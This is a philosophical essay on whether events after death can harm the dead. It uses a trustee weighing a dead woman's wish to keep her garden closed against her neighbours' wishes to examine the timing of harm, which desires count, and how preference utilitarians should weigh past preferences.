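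Hauskeller also objects that on Pitcher's view a life is never complete. He imagines spending his life on a masterpiece. Someone destroys the book after his death, so his life turns out to have been a failure. Two hundred years later a secret copy is found, so his life was a success after all. After another thousand years everyone has forgotten the book, and his life was a failure again. But if there is only one truth about how his life went, these events change only our opinion of it, as new evidence can on any question. Pitcher's view still has an uncomfortable consequence. Ada asked for her garden to stay closed for ever, so how well her life went would depend in part on what happens there in the very distant future.

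### Whether truth-making is enough for harm

Joan Callahan objects that if the harm comes before the deed, a negligent mortician who buries Zed against his wish for cremation would be to blame at the time of the harm, before the mortician has done anything wrong. Belliotti replies that defenders of Pitcher can say that blame begins with the deed, whenever the harm occurs. The reply seems right, because blame and harm have different dates in ordinary cases too. Someone who hides a bomb with a one-year timer is to blame this year for an injury that happens next year.

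Taylor accepts that later events can make earlier descriptions true and that this is usually unproblematic, but he thinks Pitcher's followers still have to show that *harming* can work the same way. Being the penultimate president is not good or bad for anyone, whereas a harm is supposed to matter to its victim. Heathwood answers in two steps. First, everyone should accept that burying Zed makes it true that he had a frustrated desire while he was alive. Second, if having a frustrated desire at a time is bad for a person at that time, then Zed was worse off while he was alive. The second step only applies a general principle about well-being to the result of the first, so it adds no further claim about later events making earlier descriptions true.

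This answers the charge that the view is metaphysically strange. But the view now depends entirely on the principle, which Taylor's allies reject. Walter Glannon, whom Scarre quotes, holds that a harm must change its victim intrinsically, and Belshaw holds much the same. Hauskeller argues that we can wrong people in their absence, just as we can remember them, but that we can't harm them in their absence, just as we can't kick or kiss them. People who share this picture will reply to Heathwood that Zed's desire was frustrated but that this did nothing to him. They disagree with Pitcher about what makes a life go well, and a better account of time won't settle that disagreement.

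Scarre tests this picture with two examples. King Priam of Troy lived to see the Greeks destroy his city and kill his children. If he had died content a little earlier, while the Greek fleet was still at sea, he would have escaped the anguish, but Scarre thinks it would be odd to conclude that all had been well with him. The second example, which is close to Bramble's case of Van Gogh, is a painter called Vin Gough who craves the approval of critics but wins it only after he has died poor and miserable. If the fall of Troy after Priam's death is bad for Priam, the painter's fame ought to be good for the painter, yet it seems to have done him no good at all.

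A critic could conclude that our reaction to Priam is a mistake. Scarre suggests that Priam's story makes us think about the solidity of what he built, while the painter's makes us think about how wretched he felt. When Scarre changes the details, our reactions change. If Priam had cared only about his own comfort, the later fall of Troy would not seem bad for him. If the painter had been confident of his talent and had worked for posterity, his later fame would seem to fulfil the main ambition of his life. The revised cases help Pitcher, since they suggest that people's judgements follow what the dead person wanted. But they are still judgements about stories, and some of our pity for Priam may come from the horror of Troy's fall for the other Trojans.

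In *Dead and Gone*, Jenkins (2011) raises a different challenge from within the desire theory, arguing that events after a death bear only on what we can know. They may reveal that a person succeeded or failed in life, but the person's desire was already satisfied or frustrated before they died. A desire satisfactionist could therefore agree that nothing after death can harm us and still explain why later events seem relevant to how a life went.

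It sounds very close to Feinberg's remark about the losing game, but revealing a fact differs from settling it. A doctor who opens an envelope with a test result reveals whether the patient is ill, and leaving the envelope shut would not make the patient any healthier. If opening the gate merely revealed that Ada's desire was already frustrated, the trustee would have no reason, as far as her desire is concerned, to leave the gate shut. But if he and everyone after him kept it locked, her desire would never have been frustrated. So on the ordinary understanding of what it takes to satisfy a desire, his action does more than provide evidence about Ada's life. It could be mere evidence only if something within Ada's lifetime had already fixed whether she got what she wanted, and it is hard to find any such thing in her case.

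### Other subjects, or none

Those who find Pitcher's view too strange can go back to placing the harm after death, and several philosophers have looked for a better subject of that harm than Feinberg's interests. Daniel Sperling proposes a "Human Subject" that always exists, though in a logical, non-material way. Christopher Frugé at first argued that when we die we stop existing as concrete beings and carry on indefinitely as abstract objects, which is what many philosophers think numbers are. Franchitti sketches a posthumous person made up of "remnants", such as someone's works, projects and relationships, but she finds this metaphysically suspect and instead bases our commitments to the dead on the relationships we had with them.

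Heathwood asks whether, on views like Sperling's and Frugé's, Ada literally becomes the abstract object and, if not, why harming it would harm her. Heathwood also asks how anyone could harm it, since it isn't conscious and doesn't seem to be the sort of thing that can fare well or badly. Belliotti's candidate, a person's biographical life, is easier to believe in, since a biography can include a burial. But he concludes that making a biography worse after someone's death doesn't harm the person, who is no longer there. He therefore gives up the claim that the other surrogates were meant to save, that events after death can harm the person who died.

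It may be simpler to reject the existence requirement outright. Harriet Baber holds that an event can be bad for someone at a time when neither they nor any substitute exists, and Frugé now prefers this view to his earlier one. On this view, the picnic in Ada's garden would be bad for her on the afternoon it takes place, which is the date most people would give if they thought it was bad for her at all.

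A defender of this view can point out that the dead stand in many relations to the present. People admire Ada, envy her and misquote her will, and none of this requires her to exist at the time. If being bad for someone is a similar relation, something can be bad for Ada when she no longer exists. But being bad for someone at a time seems to require more than being envied does, because it implies something about how well or badly they are doing then. On the afternoon of the picnic, Ada seems to have no level of well-being at all, not even the level of zero that a patient under anaesthetic might have.

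### Harm without a date

Perhaps the harm has no date. Nagel claimed that although a person has a definite place in space and time, the good and bad things that happen to them need not. This idea, which Heathwood calls atemporalism, trivially satisfies the existence requirement, because a harm with no date can't occur at a time when its victim doesn't exist.

This view is most attractive to people who think that some things are bad for us whether or not we want to avoid them, as Levenbook claims about degradation. Her argument in *Welfare and Harm After Death* leaves open when a posthumous harm occurs and is compatible with several answers. Heathwood thinks that the question needs an answer and is especially hard for accounts like hers. Suppose a man never cared whether people ridiculed him behind his back, but such ridicule is objectively bad for him. If it happens while he is alive, the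 natural date for the harm is the time of the ridicule. If it happens after his death, that date is unavailable, and he never had a desire that could supply an earlier one.

Immanuel Kant gave an answer that looks like Pitcher's. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he wrote that someone who spreads a falsehood about him a hundred years later injures him "right now", because a relation of rights is purely intellectual and does not depend on physical conditions of time. But Scarre observes that if time is irrelevant, Kant's lifetime is not special, and the slander would also injure him in the age of the dinosaurs and after the earth has burned out.

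Kant might find a subject for all those times in eternalism, the theory that past, present and future are equally real. On this theory, the dead exist in the past much as absent friends exist in other places. Scarre doubts that this kind of existence is enough. It was bad for the last dodos that sailors ate them, but no dodos are suffering that misfortune now, even if dodos are as real as anything else. He thinks it more sensible to say that the victims were the dodos alive at the time.

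Headaches are obviously bad for people while they have them, so not all harms can lack dates, even though that would make the view uniform. Restricting timelessness to objective harms that nobody feels would still leave the ridicule of a living man without a date, although it seems bad for him when it happens. Restricting it further, to objective, unfelt harms that occur after death, avoids both problems. Heathwood grants that this position is coherent but calls it "dubiously ad hoc", since the only reason for it seems to be that the dead don't fit the rule for everyone else.

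Objective accounts also face a more general doubt. Peter Railton said that what is good for a person must connect with something they would find compelling or attractive, at least if they were rational and aware. It would be alienating to hear that something was terrible for you if you could not be brought to care about it. Desire-based accounts have an advantage here. Ada cared a great deal about her garden, and the time when she cared about it is a possible date for the harm.

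### When a frustrated desire is bad

The date of the harm depends on when any frustrated desire is bad for you, since a desire and its object often occur at different times. On the time-of-desire view, it is bad for you while you have the desire, so opening the gate was bad for Ada during the years when she wanted it kept shut. On the time-of-object view, it is bad for you when the desired event fails to happen, which in Ada's case is after her death.

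The time-of-object view fits the way people usually talk. As Steven Luper notes, they don't normally think they have got what they want until it happens. But when applied to the dead, the view conflicts with the existence requirement unless someone can find a surrogate subject. It also gives odd results when the object comes before the desire. Heathwood imagines Fabienne, a new fan of the Los Angeles Dodgers, who learns that the team played in the 2018 World Series and wants them to have won it. They lost, which on the time-of-object view was bad for Fabienne in 2018, when she didn't care about baseball.

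Ott raises a similar case against Pitcher and Feinberg. He has an interest in innocent people not being killed, so he asks whether Hitler harmed him by thwarting that interest before he was born. The time-of-desire view at least places the harm within Ott's lifetime, since it begins when he acquires the interest. Ott replies that Pitcher and Feinberg can't require the interest to exist before the event, because they allow harm to people who don't exist. But they don't allow this, since they think the victim exists at the time of the harm and may be gone by the time of the event. It is still odd to suggest that Hitler's crimes were bad *for Ott*, but that is a problem about which desires bear on a person's own welfare, and it arises whatever date we give the harm.

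The time-of-desire view has its own difficulty with ordinary misfortunes. Ott describes twins born in 1960, Mrs White and Mrs Black. In 2015, a gardening accident leaves Mrs White paralysed. If both sisters had always wanted to be able to walk in old age, the view implies that Mrs White was already worse off than her sister in their healthy youth, although nobody could have detected a difference. Ott considers this absurd, and it is a real problem for the view. He also claims that Mrs White would be no worse off after the accident than before it, but this doesn't follow, because the accident brings pains and disappointments that occur only afterwards.

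Feinberg might avoid the problem by restricting his account to posthumous harms and dating other harms in the usual way. Waluchow points out that Feinberg would then have difficulty explaining why posthumous harms come before the events responsible for them when harms during life do not.

Compromise views don't help much with Ada's case. Duncan Purves suggests that the harm occurs across both the time of the desire and the time of its object, so part of it still falls when she no longer exists. Eden Lin suggests that the harm always falls at the later of the two times, which works well for Fabienne and the twins but puts Ada's harm after her death. Lin therefore adds the existence requirement to his view, which makes posthumous harm impossible.

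Every proposed date for the harm has difficulties, but the timing still matters because, under the existence requirement, something can enter Ada's whole-life total only if it was bad for her at some time when she existed. The formula for the value of an event compares whole-life totals, which have no dates, so without this requirement the trustee could count the desire frustrated by opening the gate and leave the timing to others. The time-of-desire view provides a time when Ada existed, which is the main reason most defenders of posthumous harm accept it despite the twins.

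In *Speaking of the Dead*, Scarre concludes that if the victim is the ante-mortem person, a trustee who weighs Ada's wish against the neighbours' can't dismiss hers because she is dead, since all of them were alive when they had the interests he is comparing. The number of years since her death makes no difference either, unless she cared less about the distant future. The trustee may still decide that her interest is weaker. But this reasoning doesn't distinguish between a wish that Ada died with and one that she gave up at thirty, since she was alive when she held each of them and the trustee could frustrate either.

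## Which desires still count after death

Ada wanted many things besides a closed garden. She may have hoped that a friend's marriage would last, or that a novelist she disliked would soon go out of print. If every frustrated desire is bad for the person who had it, then how well her life went may still depend on that novelist's sales. Most desire satisfactionists avoid this conclusion by counting only some desires. The trustee needs to know whether any reasonable restriction would count her wish about the garden.

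### Other people's lives and one's own

The usual example of a desire that shouldn't count comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease. He feels sympathy and strongly wants the stranger to recover. Much later, when he has forgotten the meeting, the stranger recovers, and Parfit never finds out. If all desires count, as the unrestricted theory holds, the recovery makes Parfit's own life go better. He finds this implausible, so he rejects the theory.

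Parfit suggests that a desire theorist could count only a person's desires about their own life, a view he calls the Success Theory. It excludes some but not all wishes about what happens after death. One of Parfit's strongest desires was for Venice to survive. If a flood destroys the city after his death, that isn't bad for him on the Success Theory, because his desire was about Venice. But suppose he had spent fifty years working to save it. The flood would then be bad for him, because it would mean that his life's work was in vain, which is a fact about his life. He makes the same distinction with an exiled father who can't get news of his children. If an avalanche kills one of them, the father's life is no worse on this theory. If one of them can't find work because of the education their father chose, his life is worse, because he has failed as a parent and he very much wanted to succeed.

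Ada made the garden herself and left money to look after it, so her case resembles the fifty years of work. If she had only wanted a wood on the far side of the village to stay closed, under the Success Theory the trustee could ignore that wish. Still, opening the gate may not defeat her life's work, because the neighbours would do no damage. That depends on whether she was trying to make a beautiful garden or a private one.

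Parfit thinks that Success Theorists cannot defend disregarding the dead. They agree that the father's failure is bad for him even though he never learns of it, and Parfit argues that the father's death only guarantees that he never will. This argument overlooks the fact that death also ends his existence.

It is also hard to say when a desire is about one's own life. Lukas (2010), in *Desire Satisfactionism and the Problem of Irrelevant Desires*, points out that Parfit could have wanted to live in a world where the stranger recovers. That sounds like a desire about Parfit, but it seems no more relevant to how well his life goes than the simple desire that the stranger recover. Parfit anticipates this sort of move and replies that such desires aren't really about his life, because fulfilling them makes only a Cambridge change in him, meaning a purely relational one. But everything that happens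 after Ada's death, including the opening of the gate, is only a Cambridge change in her. Applied strictly, the reply would exclude the ruin of a person's life's work as well as the stranger's recovery. To count the life's work, Parfit has to rely on the connection between the later event and what the person did while alive.

Mark Overvold, another desire satisfactionist, had a stricter test. On his view, as Heathwood reports it, a desire counts only if what you want couldn't happen at a time when you didn't exist. A desire to play the piano next Tuesday would count, because Ada can't play unless she exists then, but her desire for the gate to stay locked doesn't, because it can stay locked without her. Overvold's reason was that it is hard to see how anything that happens after we no longer exist could contribute to our self-interest, though anyone who suspects that it could will want an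 argument.

Overvold's limit also seems to exclude more than he needed. While Ada was in Lisbon for the winter, she wanted nobody to enter her garden. The garden could have stayed empty even if she hadn't existed, so the limit would exclude her desire even though she was alive. It would also exclude Feinberg's desire that people in a distant place not despise him, since people can despise someone who died long ago. Anyone who thinks the libel was bad for Feinberg while he was alive therefore has a reason to reject the limit, and that reason doesn't depend on any view about the dead.

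### Counting aims instead of desires

Heathwood mentions the suggestion that what is bad for people is the frustration of their *aims*. On this view, the important difference between the two cases is that Parfit did nothing about the stranger's disease, whereas Zed told people that he wanted to be cremated. The philosopher James Griffin similarly contrasted a stranger's success, which he merely wanted, with his children's prospering, which was one of the central ends on which the success of his life would depend. In T. M. Scanlon's example, the chemical composition of a distant star normally makes no difference to how well anyone's life goes, even if they have a desire about it, but it might for an astronomer who has devoted her life to a theory that it could refute. Ada's wish easily counts as an aim, since she wrote a will and set aside money.

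Lukas argues that a strong desire isn't enough to make something an aim. He intensely wants both to keep his job and for the earth to stay in its orbit, but only the first is an aim of his. He finds it more promising to define an aim as something you strongly want and try to bring about. But he then retells Parfit's story so that the stranger's cure becomes one of Parfit's aims. Parfit encourages the stranger and goes to enrol in medical school, where he dies. Years later, the stranger remembers Parfit's words, comes out of a suicidal depression, takes his medicine and recovers. Lukas thinks that anyone who considered the cure irrelevant to Parfit's well-being in the original story should think the same here. He prefers to count every desire, even one about Napoleon's favourite colour. On his view, aims only seem special because people want them more intensely and acquire many other desires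 while pursuing them.

Not everyone will react as Lukas does. In his version Parfit has saved someone's life, and it isn't strange to think that this makes Parfit's own life more successful, even though the success came late. The aims view has a different weakness when applied to the dead, because people can only aim at what they have had a chance to act on. If Ada had died suddenly, a week before her appointment with the solicitor, she would have had the same desire just as strongly, but perhaps not an aim. Her silence would certainly affect what the trustee owed her, but it is less clear why it should affect whether opening the gate was bad for her.

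### Worthless and cruel desires

Some desires seem irrelevant because of what they are for. Heathwood cites John Rawls's example of a man who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass, and Gilbert Harman's example of wanting to set fire to a cat for fun. It's doubtful that frustrating either desire is bad for the person who has it. David Papineau, who defends posthumous harm, therefore restricts the theory to desires for things that are worth wanting. Many wishes about what happens after death are for respectable things, such as cremation, so most of them still count under this restriction.

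Ada's wish is a harder case. Wanting to be alone in one's garden is reasonable, but wanting nobody to enjoy it after one's death could be mere possessiveness. Or she might have thought of the garden as a finished work that visitors would turn into something else, as a composer might not want a string quartet played in a lift. The trustee would have to find out her reasons and judge them. This is a real drawback for a desire theorist, because part of the theory's appeal was that what is good for Ada depends on what she cared about. Under Papineau's restriction, it also depends on whether she was right to care.

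### The roller-coaster

Richard Brandt raised a problem that is more serious for the dead, although he wasn't thinking about them. Suppose his six-year-old son has decided that he wants to ride a roller-coaster on his fiftieth birthday. Brandt thought that someone planning for the boy's lifetime well-being could ignore this desire, and he added that we ignore our own past desires too. If it is harmless to frustrate a desire that someone no longer has, then it is harmless to frustrate Ada's, because you will have lost any desire about what happens after your death by the time it matters.

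The case causes trouble for the principle on which most defenders of posthumous harm rely. Asker (2024), in *Posthumous Harm and Changing Desires*, states it roughly as follows, drawing on David Boonin's *Dead Wrong* and other works:

An act or event $E$ harms a person $B$ if

1. $B$ wants some proposition $P$ to be true, and
2. $E$ makes $P$ false.

In Boonin's example, Alice wants her ashes scattered at the top of her favourite mountain, but after she dies her husband Ted flushes them down the toilet. Ted harms Alice because he makes false what she wanted to be true. Asker notes that if harming someone means making them worse off than they would otherwise have been, the principle must also require that what the person wanted would have been true if the event had not happened. If the neighbours were going to climb over the wall anyway, the trustee might not harm Ada by unlocking the gate.

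The principle gives only a sufficient condition for harm. Someone can accept it while believing that pain and ignorance are also bad for people, and can restrict it to the desires they think relevant. But unless they restrict it, it implies that Brandt's son is harmed if he spends his fiftieth birthday on the ground.

### Requiring the desire to last

Concurrentism is the simplest response. On this view, a desire affects your well-being only if you still hold it when its object occurs or fails to occur. If you want it to stay dry for tomorrow's match, rain during the match is bad for you only if you still want it dry then. The son no longer wants his ride, so missing it costs him nothing. But Ada no longer wants anything, so opening the gate isn't bad for her, and nor is anything else that happens after her death. (R. M. Hare left past preferences out of the moral sum, but concurrentism is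 a view about what is good for a person.)

Lukas objects that concurrentism excludes too many desires. Suppose he won a ping-pong championship at school and now suspects that someone rigged it in his favour. He hopes the tournament was fair and thinks his life is better if it was, though he had no such worry at the time. A concurrentist might reply that it is true *now* that the tournament was fair, so the desire and its object overlap. But Lukas points out that it may equally be true now that Parfit's stranger will recover one day. By the same reasoning, it was true while Ada was alive that the trustee would open the gate, so concurrentism would no longer exclude her wish. To exclude it, the concurrentist has to go by the date of the event itself and accept that Lukas's hope about the tournament doesn't count either.

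*Present desire satisfaction and past well-being* gives another argument against concurrentism. It notes that we satisfy many desires over a period rather than at an instant, and argues that anyone who accepts this will find it hard to rule out longer gaps between a desire and its satisfaction. It concludes that satisfying a desire someone no longer holds can improve their *past* well-being. Ada's desire takes time to satisfy, since she wanted the garden closed year after year.

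Another response is that some desires are conditional on their own persistence. Parfit observes that if he wants to swim when the Moon rises, he may want this only if he still feels like swimming then. If he no longer does, keeping him out of the water doesn't frustrate his desire, because its condition wasn't met. Most wishes about future treats are probably like this, including most six-year-olds' birthday wishes. But wishes about what happens after death can't be, at least for people who expect death to be the end of them. As Heathwood says, nobody wants to be cremated only if they still want it when the time comes. Ada knew that she would be dead and wanted the gate locked anyway, so by this test her desire still counts and the boy's does not.

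This explains many cases well, but it makes too much depend on how the boy would have answered a question. Heathwood supposes that someone had asked him at six whether he wanted the ride even if he no longer felt like it at fifty, and that he had replied with a resounding yes. Missing the ride still seems to do him no harm. Between the ages of seven and twenty-four, Parfit most wanted to be a poet, and he wanted this even if he later came to prefer another career. He did not think that this gave him a reason to write poems in middle age. University of Oxford's *Past Desires and Well-being*, the abstract of a talk, goes further and argues that desire theorists must deny that satisfying unconditional lost desires contributes to well-being. If that is right about every lost desire, it excludes Ada's.

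### Boonin's answer and Asker's objection

Boonin accepts that frustrating an unconditional desire is bad for someone who has lost it, and tries to make this more plausible. In Asker's example, Chris has wanted for years to listen to rock music on his fiftieth birthday. A week beforehand his tastes start to change, and on the day he wants easy listening, which is what his friends play. Boonin thinks that if Chris's old desire was unconditional, the friends harm him in a *whole-life* sense, because they reduce the satisfaction of his desires across his life, but benefit him in a *remaining-life* sense, because from his birthday onwards he gets what he wants. Boonin thinks the claim that they harm Chris sounds absurd because we are considering only the rest of his life.

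Lukas explains similar cases in much the same way. Brandt described a sceptic who for most of his life wants no priest at his deathbed, but who weakens at the end and asks for one. Lukas accepts that if the old desire was strong enough, refusing the request would make the man's life better as a whole, but it would make his last moments worse, and those moments are what we naturally care about. He also considers a man who once wanted, with a strength of 10, to retire to Florida, and who now wants, with a strength of 1, to live somewhere else. If both desires count, moving to Florida scores $10 - 1 = 9$, so the man is better off there. Lukas replies that this result is bizarre only because no real person has just two desires. Someone who no longer wants to live in Florida will also want to be near his family or away from alligators, and those desires count too. These extra desires make the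 result less common, but they don't show that the old desire should count at all.

Asker argues that Boonin answers only one of two objections to the idea that Chris is harmed. Some people find the idea implausible because they are thinking about the rest of Chris's life, and Boonin answers them by distinguishing that from his life as a whole. Others find it implausible because Chris changed his mind, which they think cancels the old desire's claim on anyone. Boonin's distinction does not answer this second objection.

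Asker's main example is Andy, who wants his family to recite one poem on his eightieth birthday. He first chooses Maya Angelou's *Still I Rise*, but after careful thought replaces it with her *On Aging*. Each desire is unconditional. A few days before the party, a stroke leaves him unable to have any desires about poetry. If both desires count equally, it makes no difference to Andy's well-being which poem his family recites. Yet it seems clear that they should recite the one he last wanted. Boonin's distinction can't explain why. Because of the stroke, Andy has no desires about poetry on his birthday, so both the desire he gave up and the one that replaced it matter only to his life as a whole. The same difficulty arises when Asker moves the recital to a funeral, where the person who chose the poem is dead.

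The same problem arises for the trustee. Suppose that at thirty Ada wanted the village to have her garden for ever, even if she later changed her mind, and that at sixty she decided to keep everyone out. Opening the gate would satisfy the first desire and frustrate the second. If the two were equally strong, the trustee would have no reason, on the time-of-desire view, to prefer her last wish. If duration counts as well as strength, the first desire might even take priority. Few people would think a will should be read this way.

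### Changing one's mind and dying

The obvious repair is to add a third condition to the principle, that $B$ will not abandon the desire before the time the desire concerns. Steven Luper has defended a view of this kind. The condition excludes the desire of Brandt's son, who abandoned it, and that of Andy, who abandoned his when he chose the second poem. Ada still wanted the garden closed when she died, so opening the gate still harms her, but the trustee can disregard what she wanted at thirty and later abandoned.

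Boonin rejects this repair as ad hoc because he sees no reason why someone's well-being should depend on whether they gave up a desire or lost it involuntarily. Asker replies by appealing to promises and wills. If you promise to show a friend's painting whatever happens, and she later tells you not to bother, the promise no longer binds you. If your parents revise their will, the new one counts. A story of Parfit's seems to suggest the opposite. In it, a young Russian socialist wants to give the land he will inherit to the poor, so he makes his wife promise not to let him keep it, even if he begs her to. Years later he has lost his ideals and does beg her. Many people think she should keep her promise. Asker suggests that this is because giving land to the poor is good. If the husband had made her promise to stop him giving the land away, and then become generous, the promise would seem to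 have much less force.

These analogies help, but promises and wills exist partly to give people control, and it isn't obvious that well-being works the same way. Heathwood objects more directly. Suppose Brandt's son lost his desire to ride a roller-coaster on his fiftieth birthday because he hit his head. He didn't change his mind, but it still seems that we can ignore the desire.

Andy also lost his desire through brain damage, yet it seems that the family should respect it. One difference is that Andy decided carefully, days before the stroke, and has formed no other wishes about poetry since. If the son hit his head as a child, he has had decades to form other ideas about how to spend his birthday. If he had instead hit his head at forty-nine, after years of planning, and been left with no view on the matter, it would be less obvious that his old plans were irrelevant. This suggests that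 how someone loses a desire may matter less than whether they have gone on living and wanting other things. Ada is like Andy in that she has formed no new wishes about the garden since her death.

Douglas Portmore, who doubts that desire theories can support posthumous harm at all, raises other objections to the repair. If someone keeps switching between the two poems for his funeral, which recital harms him will depend on the day he dies. Portmore also thinks it implausible that a desire someone held for many years, and worked hard to fulfil, should count for nothing because a sudden infatuation displaced it. Parfit describes a case like this, in which he pays into a fund for Venice for fifty years and then stops caring about the city because of a new passion.

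Asker answers that the revised principle is still only a sufficient condition. It doesn't imply that frustrating an abandoned desire is harmless, so it leaves open whether the fifty years count. One can exclude passing whims by adding a fourth condition, that the desire is long-standing and stable. This seems adequate for Asker's purpose of showing that some posthumous harm exists. But if the trustee is going to add up everything that bears on Ada's well-being, he has to know whether to include the wish she had at thirty, and he can't learn that from a sufficient condition for harm.

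He might also wonder what she would have wanted if she had lived. Perhaps by ninety she would have been lonely and glad of visitors. On the revised principle, opening the gate still harms her, because she never actually gave up her desire. Asker calls such results controversial but thinks it plausible that only a person's actual desires affect their actual well-being.

### Harms that are over

The last response to Brandt accepts that the son is harmed but denies that this gives him any reason to ride. Parfit imagines waking in hospital, unsure whether he had a very painful ten-hour operation yesterday or will have an equally painful one-hour operation later today. He will remember neither. Most people would rather have had the ten-hour operation, although it involves much more pain, because it would be over. If missing the ride is bad for the son during his childhood, when he wanted it, then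 by the time he is fifty that harm is also over, and perhaps he can reasonably ignore it.

Heathwood thinks that this may preserve the idea of posthumous harm only by making such harm unimportant. Opening the gate would be bad for Ada in the years when she wanted it locked, but those years are past, so the trustee could disregard the harm too. Heathwood also lists some possible replies. It is debatable whether other people should share our preference for having our pain behind us. The preference is also less clearly rational for frustrated desires than for pain. And even if past harms matter less, they may still matter somewhat.

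Parfit's own description of the bias gives some support to the second of these doubts. He says it doesn't apply to events that give us pride or shame, which "either gild or stain our picture of our lives". A roller-coaster ride is mostly a pleasure, whereas Ada's garden was the main achievement of her life, so the bias might excuse us from caring about the ride but not about the garden. Yet becoming a poet is also something to be proud of, and Parfit's old desire still seems to give him no reason to write poems. So the bias can't fully explain why people ignore what they used to want.

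A related argument starts from Parfit's claim that we have no reason to fulfil past desires we no longer care about. Mark Vorobej inferred that posthumous events must be harmless, since the dead care about nothing. In *Past Desires and the Dead*, Luper argues that this inference equivocates and that Parfit isn't committed to its conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that one can accept Parfit's claim and still say that the harm falls on people while they are alive and do care. That seems right. Parfit was asking what a living person has reason to do for their own sake, and he explicitly set the dead aside because they can't ask themselves whether to fulfil their old desires. The trustee can ask whether to fulfil Ada's desires, and his reasons need not be those she would have if she were alive and had lost interest in the garden.

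### Limits that exclude the dead

Overvold's limit is the one most clearly designed to exclude the wishes of the dead, so it can't also be evidence that nothing after death is bad for us. The restrictions to one's own life, to aims and to worthwhile objects have independent support from the examples of the stranger and the grass-counter, but they exclude only some of those wishes.

Concurrentism excludes all of them, and there is a reason to accept it that doesn't depend on cases about the dead, since Brandt's example concerns a living man. This makes it the best argument here for ignoring Ada. But most of the cases that support it are about people who went on to want something else, and those cases equally support the narrower view that abandoned desires don't count. To choose between the two views, we need cases in which someone loses a desire without replacing it. Andy's case is one, and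 it supports counting the desire he lost.

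## How preference utilitarians count past preferences

If the trustee accepts that opening the gate would be bad for Ada, he still doesn't know what to do, because opening it would be good for the neighbours. If he decides that it wouldn't be bad for her, her wish might still count. A preference utilitarian can value the satisfaction of a preference without claiming that it benefits anyone, so the trustee could be a concurrentist about Ada's well-being and still count her wish when deciding about the gate. In either case, he needs a rule about whose preferences go into the moral sum and how much they count.

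### The set and the weights

For each option $x$, a preference utilitarian can work out

$$V(x) = \sum_{i \in S} w_i \, s_i(x)$$

and choose the option with the highest total. Here $S$ is the set of people who count, $s_i(x)$ is the combined strength of person $i$'s preferences that $x$ would satisfy, and $w_i$ is the weight those preferences get. Measuring strength is hard, but it is just as hard for the living, so the strengths below are simply stipulated. The dispute about the dead is over whether they belong in $S$ and, if they do, what their weight should be.

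Suppose Ada's wish to keep the garden closed has a strength of 10, and each of 100 neighbours has a wish to walk in it with a strength of 0.05. Opening the gate scores $100 \times 0.05 = 5$. If Ada's preferences count at full weight, keeping it closed scores 10, and the gate stays locked. If her preferences don't count, keeping it closed scores 0, and the gate opens. Two trustees who agree on every fact about Ada and her neighbours could therefore make opposite decisions because they disagree about whether to count her preferences.

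With 300 neighbours, opening the gate scores 15, so the trustee opens it whether or not Ada's preference counts. To keep it shut, the trustee would have to give her preference one and a half times the weight of a living person's. On these figures, the weight given to Ada's preference can change the outcome only if there are fewer than 200 neighbours.

Fehige and Wessels (1998), in their introduction to the collection *Preferences*, report that some people think morality can ignore some or all past preferences, such as those of the dead or those that people have revised. This view about $S$ needs a reason. Rønnow-Rasmussen looks for one by asking what a utilitarian would have to believe about value to justify each way of treating past preferences.

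### Leaving past preferences out

The trustee could leave Ada out because he thinks satisfying a preference matters only when it pleases someone. In the version of this view Rønnow-Rasmussen considers, intrinsic value lies in the pleasure that comes with experiencing a preference's fulfilment. Ada will experience nothing, so her wish gets no weight, even without a special rule about the dead.

He has two objections. The first is that if pleasure is what has value, it is hard to see why only the pleasure of getting what you want should count. People also enjoy things they had not wanted, and a utilitarian who counts those pleasures has given up pure preference utilitarianism. His second and main objection is that the view also leaves out much of what living people want. He wants his daughters to be happy whether or not he ever knows that they are. On this view, their happiness counts as satisfying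 his preference only if he hears about it and is pleased.

The second objection won't trouble people who accept the experience requirement, but the first may well persuade them, and then they have little reason not to accept hedonism. Peter Singer, who was the best-known preference utilitarian for much of his career, became a hedonist and defended the view with Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014).

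Singer's earlier view is harder to reconcile with ignoring the preferences of the dead. In *Practical Ethics*, he argued that killing a person who wants to go on living is especially wrong because it thwarts so many of that person's most important preferences. Those preferences go unsatisfied after the victim has died, so if thwarting them matters, it can matter that a preference goes unsatisfied when its holder no longer exists.

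Someone who agrees with Singer about killing could still exclude Ada by counting only people who are alive when the decision is made, which includes the murderer's victim but not Ada. But suppose that on the day before Ada dies, the trustee can secretly sign an agreement to open the garden in a year. He counts her, finds that she outweighs the 100 neighbours by 10 to 5, and doesn't sign. Two days later, he leaves her out and signs. It is hard to believe that waiting until she is dead should change the answer, since the agreement would have the same effects on the same people either way and Ada would never know of it.

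This rule treats preferences differently according to their date, which is hard to reconcile with a theory that is supposed to be impartial. Krister Bykvist, who wrote his dissertation on changing preferences, thinks preference utilitarians can solve the problem without excluding preferences just because they are past.

Wlodek Rabinowicz defended the bias by suggesting that the utilitarian attitude may be self-concern extended to everyone, so that a moral person cares about others as people naturally care about themselves. If people care mainly about their own future, as Parfit's hospital case suggests, a utilitarian's concern for others would also be directed at the future. Rønnow-Rasmussen thinks it is unclear whether people are like this, and what would follow for ethics if they were. He adds that Rabinowicz himself admitted having difficulty explaining why we shouldn't identify with a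 person in the past. The trustee can imagine being Ada at her solicitor's as easily as being a neighbour next summer.

### Counting them at full strength

If satisfaction has value whether or not anyone feels it, Ada should get a weight of 1, like everyone else. Rønnow-Rasmussen objects with the case of Tom, who has inherited his parents' house and doesn't mind whether he sells it. His sister once strongly opposed a sale but now wants one, though less strongly than she used to oppose it. If only the strength of a preference matters, Tom should keep the house, even though nobody now wants him to. Rønnow-Rasmussen finds it counter-intuitive to make a living person feel frustrated for the sake of a past preference.

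Most people would probably agree about Tom, but unlike his sister, Ada never changed her mind. A trustee who thinks abandoned desires don't count can disregard what the sister used to want and still count what Ada wanted when she died.

In Rønnow-Rasmussen's other example, which doesn't depend on anyone changing their mind, we must choose which of two worlds will go on existing. One contains living beings who are getting the pleasures and other experiences they want. In the other, everyone has died, but everything the dead had wanted is there, such as locked gardens and standing monuments that nobody sees. If the preferences of the dead were stronger in total, the unrestricted theory would imply that we should choose the empty world.

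A defender could reply that, on the time-of-desire view, the monuments are good for people during the lives they have already lived, so choosing the empty world would make those lives better. That makes the result less mysterious, but the choice would still end every living being's enjoyment for the sake of lives that are over. Most of the dead would surely have wanted someone to survive them, which makes the case unlikely to arise, but the objection depends only on the case being possible.

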